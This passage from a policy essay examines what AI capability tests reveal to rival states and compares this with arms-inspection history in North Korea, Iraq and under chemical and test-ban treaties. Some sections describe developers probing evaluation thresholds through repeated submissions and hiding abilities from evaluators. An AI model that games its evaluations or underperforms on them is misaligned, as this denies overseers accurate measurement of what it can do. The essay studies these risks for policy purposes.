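But a developer can train on the template. It can generate thousands of its own practice questions once it has seen a few examples, as Anthropic may have done for ARC-AGI-3. Generated items also provide less information than the same number of separately written ones, because a model that can solve one version can usually solve the others. If 200 items come from 20 templates, ten from each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.3, they are worth only

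$$\frac{200}{1+(10-1)\times0.3}\approx54$$

independent items. The standard error then rises from 26 points to about 50. The correlation here is invented, but it would have to be close to zero for templates to be as good as new questions.

For dangerous subjects, the state probably still needs experts to write the questions. Suppose a short question takes eight hours to write, check and try out, at $150 an hour (both figures are also invented). The 1,000 questions used up in a year of five tests would then cost $1.2 million and take 8,000 hours, or more than four people working full time. A government could easily afford the money, but it may struggle to find enough virologists who have security clearances and are willing to spend the year writing questions.

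### Why long tasks are harder to replace

Long tasks, in which a model works as an agent with software tools, take much more work to create. "The Last Ones", which the UK institute and CAISI used to test Kimi K3, is a simulated company network with about 20 computers and a 32-step route through its defenses. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it, so just checking that it can be solved would take half a working week. The designers also have to build the network and look for unintended shortcuts. If each task took 400 hours in all, 200 of them would take 80,000 hours, or more than 40 years of one person's work.

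Evaluators therefore use few long tasks, and their results are less precise. The overall cyber score for Kimi K3 came from the 41 tasks of ExploitBench, a public test in which models develop attacks on known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. UK AISI and CAISI note that the score's margin of error was larger than those of other models. With 41 simple pass-or-fail tasks, the 95% margin would be at least 106 points either way on the scale they used, where a 400-point increase means ten times the odds of passing a task.

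Partial credit helps somewhat. ExploitBench gives a model credit for each stage of an attack, and on "The Last Ones" the evaluators counted steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. But the steps aren't separate items, because a model that gets stuck at step 17 never attempts the remaining 15.

Material for new long tasks can also run short. ExploitBench needs real flaws in one piece of software, so its makers can add tasks only as fast as people find new flaws. A simulated network is easier to alter, and an evaluator could change its passwords and computer names in an afternoon. But if a developer had the log of one successful run, its next model could still learn the route through the network from that log.

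## What do the questions reveal about the state that asks them?

A rival that gets hold of a test can learn from it without training a model on it. The questions are clues to what the testing state's officials worry about, what they already know and how good their evaluators are.

### What an analyst could work out

Suppose the tested state's intelligence service obtains the log of the 100-item hacking test and sorts the items by target. If 30 involve software that controls water pumps and two involve banks, the testing state may be more worried about its water supply than its banks. This is weak evidence, because evaluators also choose tasks that are easy to build and grade, and they may have hired someone who knew about pumps.

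Specific details reveal more than a test's general topic. Every government worries about its water supply, but a task that reproduces a discontinued pump controller with one utility's unusual settings suggests that the utility still uses it and that someone has found a way to break into it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes a related risk. Researchers who want to estimate how much damage AI hacking could do to a country's digital infrastructure may need detailed knowledge of that infrastructure, which they could end up revealing to a rival by working with it on the problem. Evaluators can avoid this by inventing a network, but then they learn less about the real one.

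Governments guard such weaknesses even from allies. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that in September the White House asked the two companies to withhold new models from British testers while it took steps to secure American systems. That request concerned access to the models, but a test item copied from an unrepaired American system would be sensitive for much the same reason.

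The timing of questions can also reveal what the testing state knows. If twenty questions about an obscure technique appear two months after the rival's laboratory secretly began using it, the rival will suspect a spy. Arms inspectors run a similar risk when they ask to visit a particular site. The rival may also notice what the test leaves out, though a log from one evening may cover only part of the test.

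Encryption is a current example of why a test's details matter. In December, VandeHei (2026) linked a secret effort by the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US codebreaking agency, to alarm over encryption in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. A rival can therefore learn from the news that American officials worry about AI and codes, but not which cipher worries them most. A test that asked a Chinese model to attack one particular cipher would be a strong hint.

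A rival may be able to infer the alarm threshold from the testing state's reactions, even though the threshold isn't normally in the prompts. If officials raise the alarm about a model that solves 55 items and ignore one that solves 45, the threshold probably lies in between. A developer that has the items and can submit new versions of its model could train one version to solve exactly 50 items, then another to solve 25 or 75 depending on the result, and keep halving the range. Seven submissions would be enough to find a threshold anywhere from 1 to 100. Even pass-or-fail results, which reveal little about the questions, would reveal the threshold this way unless the evaluator limited the number of submissions.

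### What the elicitation method gives away

The log also contains much of the elicitation method, which the developer can compare with its own best methods. The model in the earlier example, with a 5% chance of success on each attempt, would solve about 92% of the items with fifty attempts at each, but only about 40% with ten. If the log shows that the evaluators allowed only ten, the rival learns that the testing state underestimates the model, and roughly by how much. It can leave that underestimate in place by keeping quiet, without having to cheat on the test.

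If the evaluators' methods are better than the developer's, the developer can copy them. Bucknall and colleagues point out that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks. Evaluators found the instruction useful for measuring a model's ability, and some developers now include it in the standing instructions of their reasoning models to improve performance.

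That example also suggests that many elicitation techniques don't stay valuable for long. Researchers published this one, and a company that sells AI models has good reason to look for others, usually with more staff and computing power than a government evaluator. The techniques most worth protecting are probably those that a commercial developer wouldn't find on its own, such as software that connects a model to an intelligence agency's hacking tools, or extra training on classified examples.

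### Why evaluations are hard to share

Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas in which rivals could cooperate on AI safety: research on verification, shared protocols (agreed procedures and good practice), infrastructure such as software and computers, and evaluations. For each, they ask whether cooperation could advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information or give a partner a chance to do harm. They judge cooperation to be easier on verification research and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't advise rivals to avoid the harder areas.

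Verification starts from a claim somebody has already made, such as how much computing power went into training a model. The partners can often limit the check to facts they are willing to share. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed observation flights over their territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Protocols mostly record what all the partners already know. An evaluation is meant to uncover something new, so it is harder to agree in advance on limits to what it will reveal.

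Apart from the risk of sharing elicitation methods, Bucknall and colleagues worry that a quantitative test for a dangerous ability gives anyone trying to build that ability a way to measure progress. A team trying to make a model better at hacking could train ten versions, run the test on each and continue with the best. Unlike training to the test, this may make the model more dangerous, and testing it on new questions would only confirm the improvement.

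Some tests also require partners to share sensitive information about the subject being tested, such as hacking, or dangerous knowledge, such as weapons research. In a joint exercise, each side may need privileged access to the other's models and testing systems, and a dishonest partner could use that access to tamper with them.

Many subjects carry little of this risk. Bucknall and colleagues mention tests of whether a model produces false or biased content, and research on making evaluations more reliable, which could include the contamination problem. Countries can also share general testing software, such as the UK institute's Inspect, without sharing any questions. Bucknall and colleagues see a possible benefit in developers chasing a high score if the test measures safety, though this would help only if the developer made the model safer in general.

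The argument is plausible but rests on examples, and nobody has measured how much a rival would gain from a leaked test. The counterpoint is also of limited practical use, because an agreement on dangerous abilities would seldom need to cover the harmless subjects. Two governments could share every question in a test for biased answers and still learn nothing about each other's hacking models. Verification and evaluation also overlap, since verifying a claim that a model can't design a cyberattack requires testing whether it can.

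The US and China have so far discussed the easier kind of cooperation. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, an American official quoted in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* described plans for a "protocol" on best practices to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. The two governments could agree on such a protocol without showing each other any test items. From the Chinese side, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) argues for practical cooperation alongside competition.

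### The reasons official testers give

The AI Safety Institute (2024), now the UK's AI Security Institute, said it kept the details of its methodology confidential "to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed", meaning that developers might game the tests. It also said it would publish only some of its results and would restrict proprietary, sensitive or national security information. The restriction on national security information could cover what a test reveals about British fears or weaknesses, but the institute didn't say so.

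The US government has gone further and classified part of its testing. An executive order printed in the Federal Register (2026) in June requires officials to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' advanced hacking abilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models meet it. Officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The NSA is an obvious choice for such a test because it knows a great deal about breaking into computers, but that knowledge also means its questions could reveal more than a civilian agency's.

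The White House has also refused to release its voluntary framework for testing advanced models. It finalized the framework in August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents, and the government declined to release them despite an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

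The refusal is weaker evidence about test secrecy than it might seem. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists the 30 withheld records, which total 60 pages. The government cited possible "grave damage to national security", but 28 of them were messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a model before its release. The government said it had drawn the partners' names from confidential customer lists. The framework is seven pages long, which leaves little room for test questions.

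CAISI has also become less public about its work. In June the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on the abilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). CAISI still published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July, so the order may have taken effect slowly or exempted foreign models. By November it had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which also describes it as tiny and without a permanent leader. A staff shortage could explain some of the decline in publishing.

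### When companies test each other

OpenAI and Anthropic have faced a milder version of the problem. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September that the two American companies had nearly reached an agreement. According to a Chinese summary of that report, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the companies and their lawyers discussed a legally binding contract earlier in the year. Each would have used an API to test the other's models for weaknesses and possible dangers, but only those already on sale. Both promised not to retain the other's data from the tests.

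Confidentiality evidently shaped these terms, but there is no good evidence that it ended the talks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) quotes coverage saying that the companies dropped the deal "for unknown reasons". Ehsan's own explanation is that a tester would learn where its competitor's model breaks and could use the answers to train a cheaper copy. Ehsan also thinks a written warning from a competitor would expose a company to lawsuits if it released the model anyway. The tested company would also have learned about the tester, since the questions would have shown which weaknesses the tester's researchers knew how to find.

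The companies still cooperate to some extent. In September, OpenAI said it had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*).

Outside evaluators who work inside AI companies raise a similar problem. Anthropic and OpenAI fear these evaluators could take trade secrets to competitors, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). One precaution under discussion is to have company employees watch the evaluators work. That may protect the company's secrets, but the employees would also see the evaluators' prompts and tools. A state that admitted foreign evaluators would almost certainly insist on watching them too.

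### How much is already public?

A rival doesn't need a leak to learn the broad subjects that Western governments test. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute has studied more than 30 systems and lists hacking, chemistry and biology among the subjects it tests. The report shows representative subsets of the institute's full collection of tasks. In 2024 the institute had already disclosed that it used 101 microbiology questions and that models' accuracy on them had risen from about 5% to 60% in two years. It also publishes results for individual models, and in 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated cyberattacks from start to finish.

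A rival that finds biology questions in a leaked British test has learned almost nothing new. The serious losses would be the thresholds, the details of elicitation, and the small share of items based on intelligence reports, unrepaired systems or unusual techniques. A testing state could keep those items for open-weight models and send only ordinary ones over a rival's API, but it would then test closed models less thoroughly, and those may well be the rival's best.

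The testing state could also hide a sensitive subject among decoys. It might disguise 40 questions about one laboratory technique by writing 40 about each of nine others. At the invented rate used earlier, eight hours and $1,200 per question, the 360 decoys would cost $432,000 and take 2,880 hours of experts' time. The rival might still identify the real subject if the questions about it were noticeably better than the decoys.

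### When it helps to show what you test for

Secrecy can work against a state that wants to deter cheating. Suppose a developer would gain $G$ by hiding an ability and lose $C$ if the evaluators discovered it. If it thinks the chance of discovery is $q$, it will hide the ability when

$$G>qC.$$

If $C$ is four times $G$, the developer will cheat whenever it thinks its chance of being caught is below 25%. Even if the evaluator has a 40% chance of catching it, the developer won't be deterred if it believes the chance is 10%. Telling the developer more would help, unless the explanation also showed it how to evade the test. If that lowered the real chance to 15%, the developer would again benefit from cheating.

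The state could try to demonstrate its skill without explaining its methods. A neutral party could secretly train some models to underperform, and the evaluators could announce how many they had caught. But a demonstration can go badly, and a rival that read the evaluators' poor results in the UK auditing contest might reasonably conclude that hiding an ability was fairly safe.

Openness can also reassure a rival that a test isn't a cover for spying. The tested state may be more willing to allow the test if it can see that the questions concern attacks on power stations and not its company's training methods. The testing state could show it a few sample questions, or run the same test on its own models and publish the scores. A public threshold would equally help governments that want to stay well below it and those that want to stop just short of it.

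Rivals have occasionally shared safety technology when both stood to benefit. In the early 1960s the US gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorized detonation of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without giving away weapons secrets. A hacking test is harder to share, because a developer could use it to check that it had removed a dangerous ability from its model, but could just as easily use it to improve that ability.

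## What have arms inspectors' requests given away?

Like AI evaluators, arms inspectors can give away what they know by what they ask for. An inspector who asks to see a particular building tells the host that somebody suspects it. The host can then clear out the building, refuse entry or start looking for a spy. The host learns less if the inspectors were likely to ask about that building anyway.

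Suppose a state has 100 military sites and is hiding a banned weapons program at one of them. Inspectors choose five sites to visit. If they know nothing, they choose at random, and the secret site has a 5% chance of being on the list. If they have had a tip, they include it 90% of the time. Before the list arrives, the host thinks there is a 20% chance that its secret has leaked. When it sees the secret site on the list, it should raise its estimate to

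$$P(\text{leak}\mid\text{picked})=\frac{0.2\times0.9}{0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.05}=\frac{0.18}{0.22}\approx82\%.$$

If the site isn't on the list, the estimate falls to less than 3%, which is also useful for the host to know.

The inspectors can hide their interest by adding decoys, sites they have no particular reason to suspect. If they always visit 30 sites, a random list includes the secret one 30% of the time, and the host's estimate rises only to

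$$\frac{0.2\times0.9}{0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.3}=\frac{0.18}{0.42}\approx43\%.$$

That is still more than twice the original estimate, and it takes six times as many inspections. The inspectors would have to visit about 53 sites to keep the estimate down to 30%.

Inspectors also have to treat decoys like real targets. If they spend an hour at each of 29 sites and two days drilling through the floor of the thirtieth, the host will know which one they care about. Return visits can also reveal the target. If the secret site appears on two independently drawn lists of five, the host's estimate of the probability that it is the target rises to about 99%. With two lists of 30, the estimate rises to about 69%.

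A state that wants to test a rival's unreleased AI model has a similar problem, because naming the model reveals that the state knows it exists. The state could instead ask to test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, but the rival would then have to open much more of its work to inspection.

### North Korea, 1992–93

In April 1992, North Korea came under full inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium from reactor fuel only once, in 1990, and that this had produced about 100 grams, too little for even a crude bomb.

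Inspectors wiped surfaces inside the glove boxes, sealed cabinets in which workers had handled freshly purified plutonium. Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, explains how these swipes contradicted the declaration. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, slowly decays into americium-241. Purification removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows how long ago the purification took place. Plutonium-241 has a half-life of about 14 years, so after $t$ years the ratio is roughly

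$$\frac{\text{americium-241}}{\text{plutonium-241}}\approx2^{t/14}-1.$$

Plutonium purified one, two or three years before the test would have about 5, 10 or 16 americium atoms for every 100 remaining atoms of plutonium-241. The IAEA's results pointed to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

The plutonium traces in the waste didn't match the declared plutonium either. IAEA head Hans Blix compared the two to "gloves which don't match" in a statement to the UN Security Council (IAEA, 1993). But he said the analysis couldn't show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

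North Korea had voluntarily let the inspectors take these samples. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from the US national laboratory PNNL, people involved in the inspections recall that North Korea didn't know how powerful the technique was. The IAEA had only recently gained access to it, after its experience in Iraq. The request for a swipe therefore gave away very little, but the IAEA revealed what swipes could do when it asked North Korea to explain the results.

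The IAEA's requests to visit buildings were more revealing. In September 1992, its officials visited two sites at North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear complex that they suspected of storing nuclear waste. One had nothing to do with nuclear work. It may have served as a decoy, but nothing suggests that the officials chose it as one. The other looked like a one-story building with military equipment inside. The IAEA later learned from satellite pictures taken during its construction that it had a lower floor, which North Korea had hidden behind earth.

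Blix then asked to go back. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) says that in a December cable Blix said the agency was interested only in the spaces under the floor. He meant this to reassure North Korea that the inspectors weren't after military secrets. But the officials had seen no basement in September, so the request also revealed to North Korea that the IAEA had another source.

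The IAEA also wanted to inspect an outdoor waste site that North Korea had covered with soil. Earlier satellite images showed a layout like that of other radioactive waste stores, according to 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023). It isn't clear whether the inspectors' questions prompted North Korea to bury the site. Blix said pictures from the fall of 1992 showed the work in progress, which would put it after the IAEA began asking about inconsistencies that summer. Albright cites a US official who said that North Korea camouflaged the sites shortly before inspections began. If that is right, North Korea hid the site in preparation for the inspections, before the inspectors' questions could have prompted it.

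In February 1993 the IAEA requested a special inspection, which goes beyond the routine visits to declared sites. The agency showed the satellite pictures to its governing board in a closed session, and the board backed the request. North Korea refused, objecting that the sites were military and that the IAEA was using information from a third party. In March it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it suspended its withdrawal in June. In an official statement circulated by Pak (1995), in *Letter dated 21 March 1995 from the Permanent Representative*, North Korea called the pictures forged and the inspections espionage.

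### What North Korea and others learned

The pictures helped to persuade the board, but other governments also learned from them how to avoid being caught the same way. A state that wants to hide a basement has to conceal it from the start of construction, because an analyst can compare the finished building with old photographs. Any government could also read about the americium method in Albright's article the following year. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, saw the episode as a useful precedent for the agency's access to national intelligence.

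North Korea's later behavior suggests that it had learned which evidence mattered. In spring 1994 it unloaded the fuel from its small reactor. The IAEA wanted to select a few hundred fuel rods from known positions in the core, because measuring them could show whether the fuel was the original load from 1986. This request revealed that the fuel would be useless as evidence if the rods' positions were lost. North Korea refused to let the inspectors select rods during the unloading, and offered to let them sample rods later from the storage pond. The IAEA rejected this because it wouldn't know where in the core each rod had been.

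North Korea unloaded the fuel faster than the IAEA expected, working around the clock with a new machine. In June the IAEA declared that it could no longer select the rods it needed. North Korea maintained that it had kept later measurement technically possible. Fischer thought the hasty unloading had made it virtually impossible to reconstruct the reactor's history.

In 1998 GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, reported that North Korea was still not letting the IAEA monitor its liquid waste tanks. Removing or altering that waste could have destroyed evidence of how much plutonium North Korea had made.

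Sampling came up again in 2008, during talks on dismantling the program. In October, the US said North Korea had agreed to environmental and waste sampling at its declared sites. By December, North Korea was objecting that the written agreement didn't mention samples and comparing the demand to a house search, according to 38 North's *Lessons from the Unhappy History of Verification in North Korea* (2018). The Arms Control Association reported that US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice said about 80% of the verification protocol was agreed and the remaining dispute was over scientific procedures for sampling soil.

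North Korea's refusal to allow sampling fits a government that had been caught by it once and didn't want that to happen again. But North Korea also had other reasons to resist, and refusing samples was a way to bargain as well as to hide evidence. 38 North emphasizes that the US had moved verification to an earlier stage than the parties had agreed, and that South Korea and Japan were threatening to withhold energy aid.

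Knowing about a detection method doesn't always help a state defeat it. Blix estimated that separating one kilogram of plutonium produces about 200 cubic meters of waste, which is much harder to hide than the plutonium. Americium keeps building up in plutonium whether or not the host knows that inspectors will measure it. Training a model on leaked test items is much easier than defeating either of these methods.

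### UN inspections in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had to find and eliminate Iraq's banned missiles and its chemical and biological weapons, while the IAEA dealt with its nuclear program. According to the Washington Institute's *Uncovering Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction*, UNSCOM had to rely on intelligence from UN member governments, though its own experts assessed that intelligence. The sites UNSCOM chose to inspect could therefore show Iraq what those governments knew.

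Iraq tried to learn UNSCOM's plans before inspectors reached a site. Charles Duelfer, a former deputy head of UNSCOM, told Washington File (2002) that Iraq compiled profiles of the inspectors and their expertise, tracked their travel long before they arrived, and spied on their planning. If a team includes three missile engineers and no biologists, the host can guess its purpose before the team names a site. Iraq also stalled inspectors while it removed material from sites, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Iraq Weapons Inspections*.

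The inspectors' questions also helped Iraq decide how much to admit. The Heritage Foundation's *Disarming Iraq* describes a strategy of "cheat and retreat", in which Iraq admitted only what the inspectors already knew. Until July 1995, Iraq denied having had a biological weapons program, and it admitted to one only after the inspectors had repeatedly confronted it with evidence. Presenting evidence was often the only way to get an admission, but it also showed Iraq which secrets the inspectors had not yet discovered.

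Inspections sometimes prompted concealment that someone observed. *Iraq Concealment* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2008) gives UNSCOM's account of one case. In June 1991, IAEA inspectors found equipment for enriching uranium at a military site in Abu Ghraib. Iraq blocked their access, but on June 28 they photographed undeclared equipment. Two days later Iraq set up a high-level committee to decide what to do about its remaining weapons and material, and on July 7 it declared a nuclear program.

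During that same week, more than 100 vehicles gathered at Al Alam, a dry riverbed north of Tikrit. Iraq later said that about ten truckloads of missile equipment had gone there for destruction. UNSCOM found that no destruction took place until July 22, after the vehicles had left, and suspected that Iraq had hidden much of the material, which Iraq denied. UNSCOM's account doesn't explain how it knew about the vehicles, but by confronting Iraq with this information, UNSCOM revealed that the site had been watched.

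In July 1992, UNSCOM asked to search Iraq's agriculture ministry because it had reliable information that the building held archives on banned weapons. The request revealed the target to Iraq, which kept inspectors out for about three weeks. Evidence collected there afterward was consistent with someone having removed items during the delay, according to a United Nations chronology.

UNSCOM discovered how much it had missed after Hussein Kamal, who had run Iraq's military industry, defected in August 1995. Iraq then handed over many documents showing that it had misled the commission for four years. According to UNSCOM's January 1999 report, circulated by Türk and van Walsum (1999) in *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives*, the commission had to revise earlier positive conclusions about Iraq's compliance. It began to investigate the people and organizations responsible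 for the concealment, as well as the weapons.

Inspectors could use the information their requests gave away. If a request made the host move something while satellites or people on the ground were watching, the movement could lead inspectors to what they were looking for. UNSCOM came to treat convoys that moved in response to inspections as further evidence of concealment.

A host may have things to hide other than banned weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the office responsible for hiding Iraq's weapons programs also protected President Saddam Hussein. To use invented figures, suppose there is a 90% chance that trucks leave before an inspection if the site contains banned weapons, and a 60% chance if it contains only the president's security files. An inspector who initially thought the two equally likely should raise the probability of weapons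 from 50% to only 60% after seeing the trucks leave. Iraq's behavior was ambiguous in this way. According to Coe and Vaynman, it had suspended its programs by 1996 but was still obstructing inspections.

Outside intelligence also ran short. A former UNSCOM member wrote in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn that the inspectors had "used up all our good intelligence", that fewer defectors were coming forward, and that Iraq had learned countermeasures. Tips went out of date, so the inspectors couldn't save the best ones for later. The Washington Institute claimed that Iraq changed its concealment system every 30 days.

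### The empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In the summer of 1998, US satellites photographed thousands of North Koreans digging into a hillside at Kumchang-ri, about 25 miles northwest of Yongbyon, according to a news report republished by Global Policy Forum. The US suspected that North Korea was reviving its nuclear program in violation of a 1994 agreement. North Korea denied this and at first demanded $300 million to let Americans see the site.

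In March 1999, the two countries agreed on a visit. The US promised a pilot project to help North Korea grow potatoes and continued to send food, which it insisted was purely humanitarian, according to the Arms Control Association. North Korea received 600,000 tons of food after the inspection, according to *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* by NTI, a US nonprofit that works on nuclear threats. The food was worth about $300 million, the same amount North Korea had originally demanded.

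Fourteen Americans visited a suspect site in North Korea in May 1999 and found no reactor, only a large, unfinished and empty tunnel complex. The US State Department said construction wasn't far enough along for it to expect any relevant equipment, as Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999) reported. A second team found the site unchanged a year later, according to Washington File's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

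The visits showed that the site wasn't a working nuclear facility, but they couldn't show what North Korea had meant to build there. It had learned of the suspicion months earlier and could have changed its plans, and NTI notes that critics argued it could still convert the tunnels later. There is no good evidence that it did either.

By asking for access, the US had revealed that its satellites had noticed the digging and that it couldn't tell from pictures what the digging was for. It had also shown that it would pay to inspect a suspicious hole. Kim, in *Response to Haksoon Paik's Essay*, a commentary sympathetic to North Korea, joked about the "admission fee" the Americans had paid to see an empty tunnel. A state that knew what looked suspicious from above could dig another one, either to sell a visit or to make its accuser look foolish. But paying for a few visits was much better than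 abandoning the 1994 agreement over a false alarm.

### What treaties require of a request

Some treaties specify what an accuser has to disclose. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, lets any member request a challenge inspection of a suspected site in another member's territory. The request must name the country, the inspectors' point of entry, and the site's size and type, according to the treaty text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. It must also describe the suspected violation and include "all appropriate information" behind the concern.

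The word "appropriate" gives the accuser some room to protect its sources. The accuser can also delay naming the exact location, but the host must receive it at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country. The host may then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site, so it could have five days to clean up. The host has to start recording vehicles leaving the site within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival, which should make it harder to remove large equipment unnoticed.

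The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which hasn't entered into force, requires more information. A state requesting an on-site inspection must give the estimated location, depth and time of the suspected explosion, with margins of error, and all the data on which it bases the request. It may propose an inspection area of up to 1,000 square kilometers.

An accuser may be able to meet these requirements without revealing any secrets, because the treaty has an international network of seismic and other sensors whose data all members can see. If the network picks up the explosion, the accuser can rely on that data. If only the accuser's own secret sensor picks it up, the accuser has to hand over data that could show the host how sensitive the sensor is. The treaty also allows members to use their own intelligence-gathering technology, but not spying that violates international law.

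Voting rules also affect how much evidence an accuser needs to show. Under the test ban treaty, at least 30 of the 51 executive council members would have to approve an inspection. A challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it within 12 hours, so an accuser under that treaty has less need to win over other governments by showing them secret evidence.

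### Why has nobody requested a challenge inspection?

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has publicly requested a challenge inspection, even though the US repeatedly accused Iran of violations in the treaty's early years. The Arms Control Association (2021) was still urging members to set a precedent by requesting one.

Fear of exposing intelligence is a plausible reason not to request an inspection, but it doesn't easily explain why the US didn't request one in Syria. In April 2018 the US and its allies fired missiles at sites that they said were part of Syria's chemical weapons program. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) cites Paul Walker of the environmental group Green Cross International, who asked why the US hadn't requested an inspection if it had such specific intelligence. A missile strike reveals which buildings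 the attacker suspects at least as clearly as an inspection request does.

A state that strikes a suspected site doesn't have to give an international body the information behind its suspicion, and it may care more about destroying the building than about keeping a source there. The US may therefore still have been concerned about its sources when it carried out the strike. But the strike suggests that revealing the location of suspected sites wasn't the main obstacle.

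In Syria's case, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the treaty, sent special missions to investigate reported attacks and check Syria's declarations. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the negotiators had intended members to use the treaty's formal procedures, including challenge inspections, for such cases. Once special missions were at work, members had less reason to try an untested procedure.

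An accuser may also fear finding nothing. When the US found nothing at Kumchang-ri, it could at least say that North Korea had invited its team. A failed challenge inspection would be more embarrassing, and might help a guilty state that had moved its weapons in time. The accused state might also retaliate by demanding to inspect one of the accuser's sites.

Finally, challenge inspections carry a stigma because nobody requests them. The IAEA's special inspections had the same problem before 1993. Participants in PNNL's oral history recall that countries were reluctant to use them because a request implied guilt, and Fischer called the procedure "very confrontational" after North Korea's refusal. If countries had made a few challenge requests every year, including some on weak suspicions, each request would have revealed less about the accuser's intelligence and been less insulting.

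The stigma and the availability of other procedures probably explain more of the treaty's record than fear for sources does. This is hard to test because governments rarely explain why they didn't make a request. Protecting a source could easily have been decisive in a case that never became public.

### Secrets on the inspected side

Coe and Vaynman's theory concerns the opposite leak, in which inspectors learn things about the host that are unrelated to the agreement. The host has to be open enough for the other side to catch cheating. But if inspections reveal too much about the host's defenses, the other side may do better by attacking or building up its own arms than by keeping the agreement. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off, and argue that an agreement that needs inspections is possible only if some level of openness would expose cheating without revealing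 too much.

They first consider an agreement without inspections, which the monitoring state checks using only its own spies and satellites. Let $\tau$ be the chance that it detects cheating in a given period, and $\lambda$ the chance that an attempt to build the banned weapons succeeds in that period. The attempt costs $k$. Let $S$ be the total benefit of the agreement to both sides, which is the most the monitoring state could offer as a reward for compliance, and $G$ how much better off the cheater would be with the weapons than if caught without them. If $\delta$ measures how much the states value the next period compared with this one, an agreement is possible when

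$$\delta\left[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)\right]S\ \ge\ -k+\delta\lambda G.$$

The left side is the reward a cheater should expect to lose, either because it succeeds and reveals its new weapons or because it fails and gets caught. The right side is what it should expect to gain. With the invented values $\delta=0.95$, $\lambda=0.2$, $S=4$, $k=0.2$ and $G=10$, the agreement works only if $\tau$ is at least about 31%.

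In the model, the monitoring state's ability to detect cheating is fixed, but requests can reduce it. Suppose spies and satellites give that state a 35% chance of detecting cheating in each period. The state asks about a suspicious building, the host works out which informant reported it, and the chance falls to 25%. The agreement is then no longer viable. Coe and Vaynman's own trade-off concerns what the host reveals, though they mention related work by Carnegie and Carson on how disclosing evidence of cheating can weaken a state's future ability to detect it.

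There is good evidence that host states worry about what inspections would reveal. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because they would have shown how small its stocks of war material were. One minister called this the "bareness of the cupboard". The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies and newspapers could easily count, so nobody had to request an inspection or admit inspectors.

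Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared the US would use them to overthrow Saddam, not because it had weapons to hide. The US was supporting efforts to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams. This convincingly explains the later obstruction, but in the early 1990s Iraq was also hiding real weapons programs, as the documents it handed over in 1995 showed.

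Decoys protect the inspectors' secrets but can expose more of the host's. In the example of the 100 sites, increasing the list from five to 30 halves the host's estimate of the probability that its secret has leaked, but lets inspectors into 25 more military sites. If each visit has an independent 2% chance of revealing an important secret unrelated to the agreement, the chance of at least one leak rises from about 10% to 45%. A host with nothing banned to hide might reasonably accept five visits and refuse 30.

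## How can dangerous knowledge be tested without passing it on?

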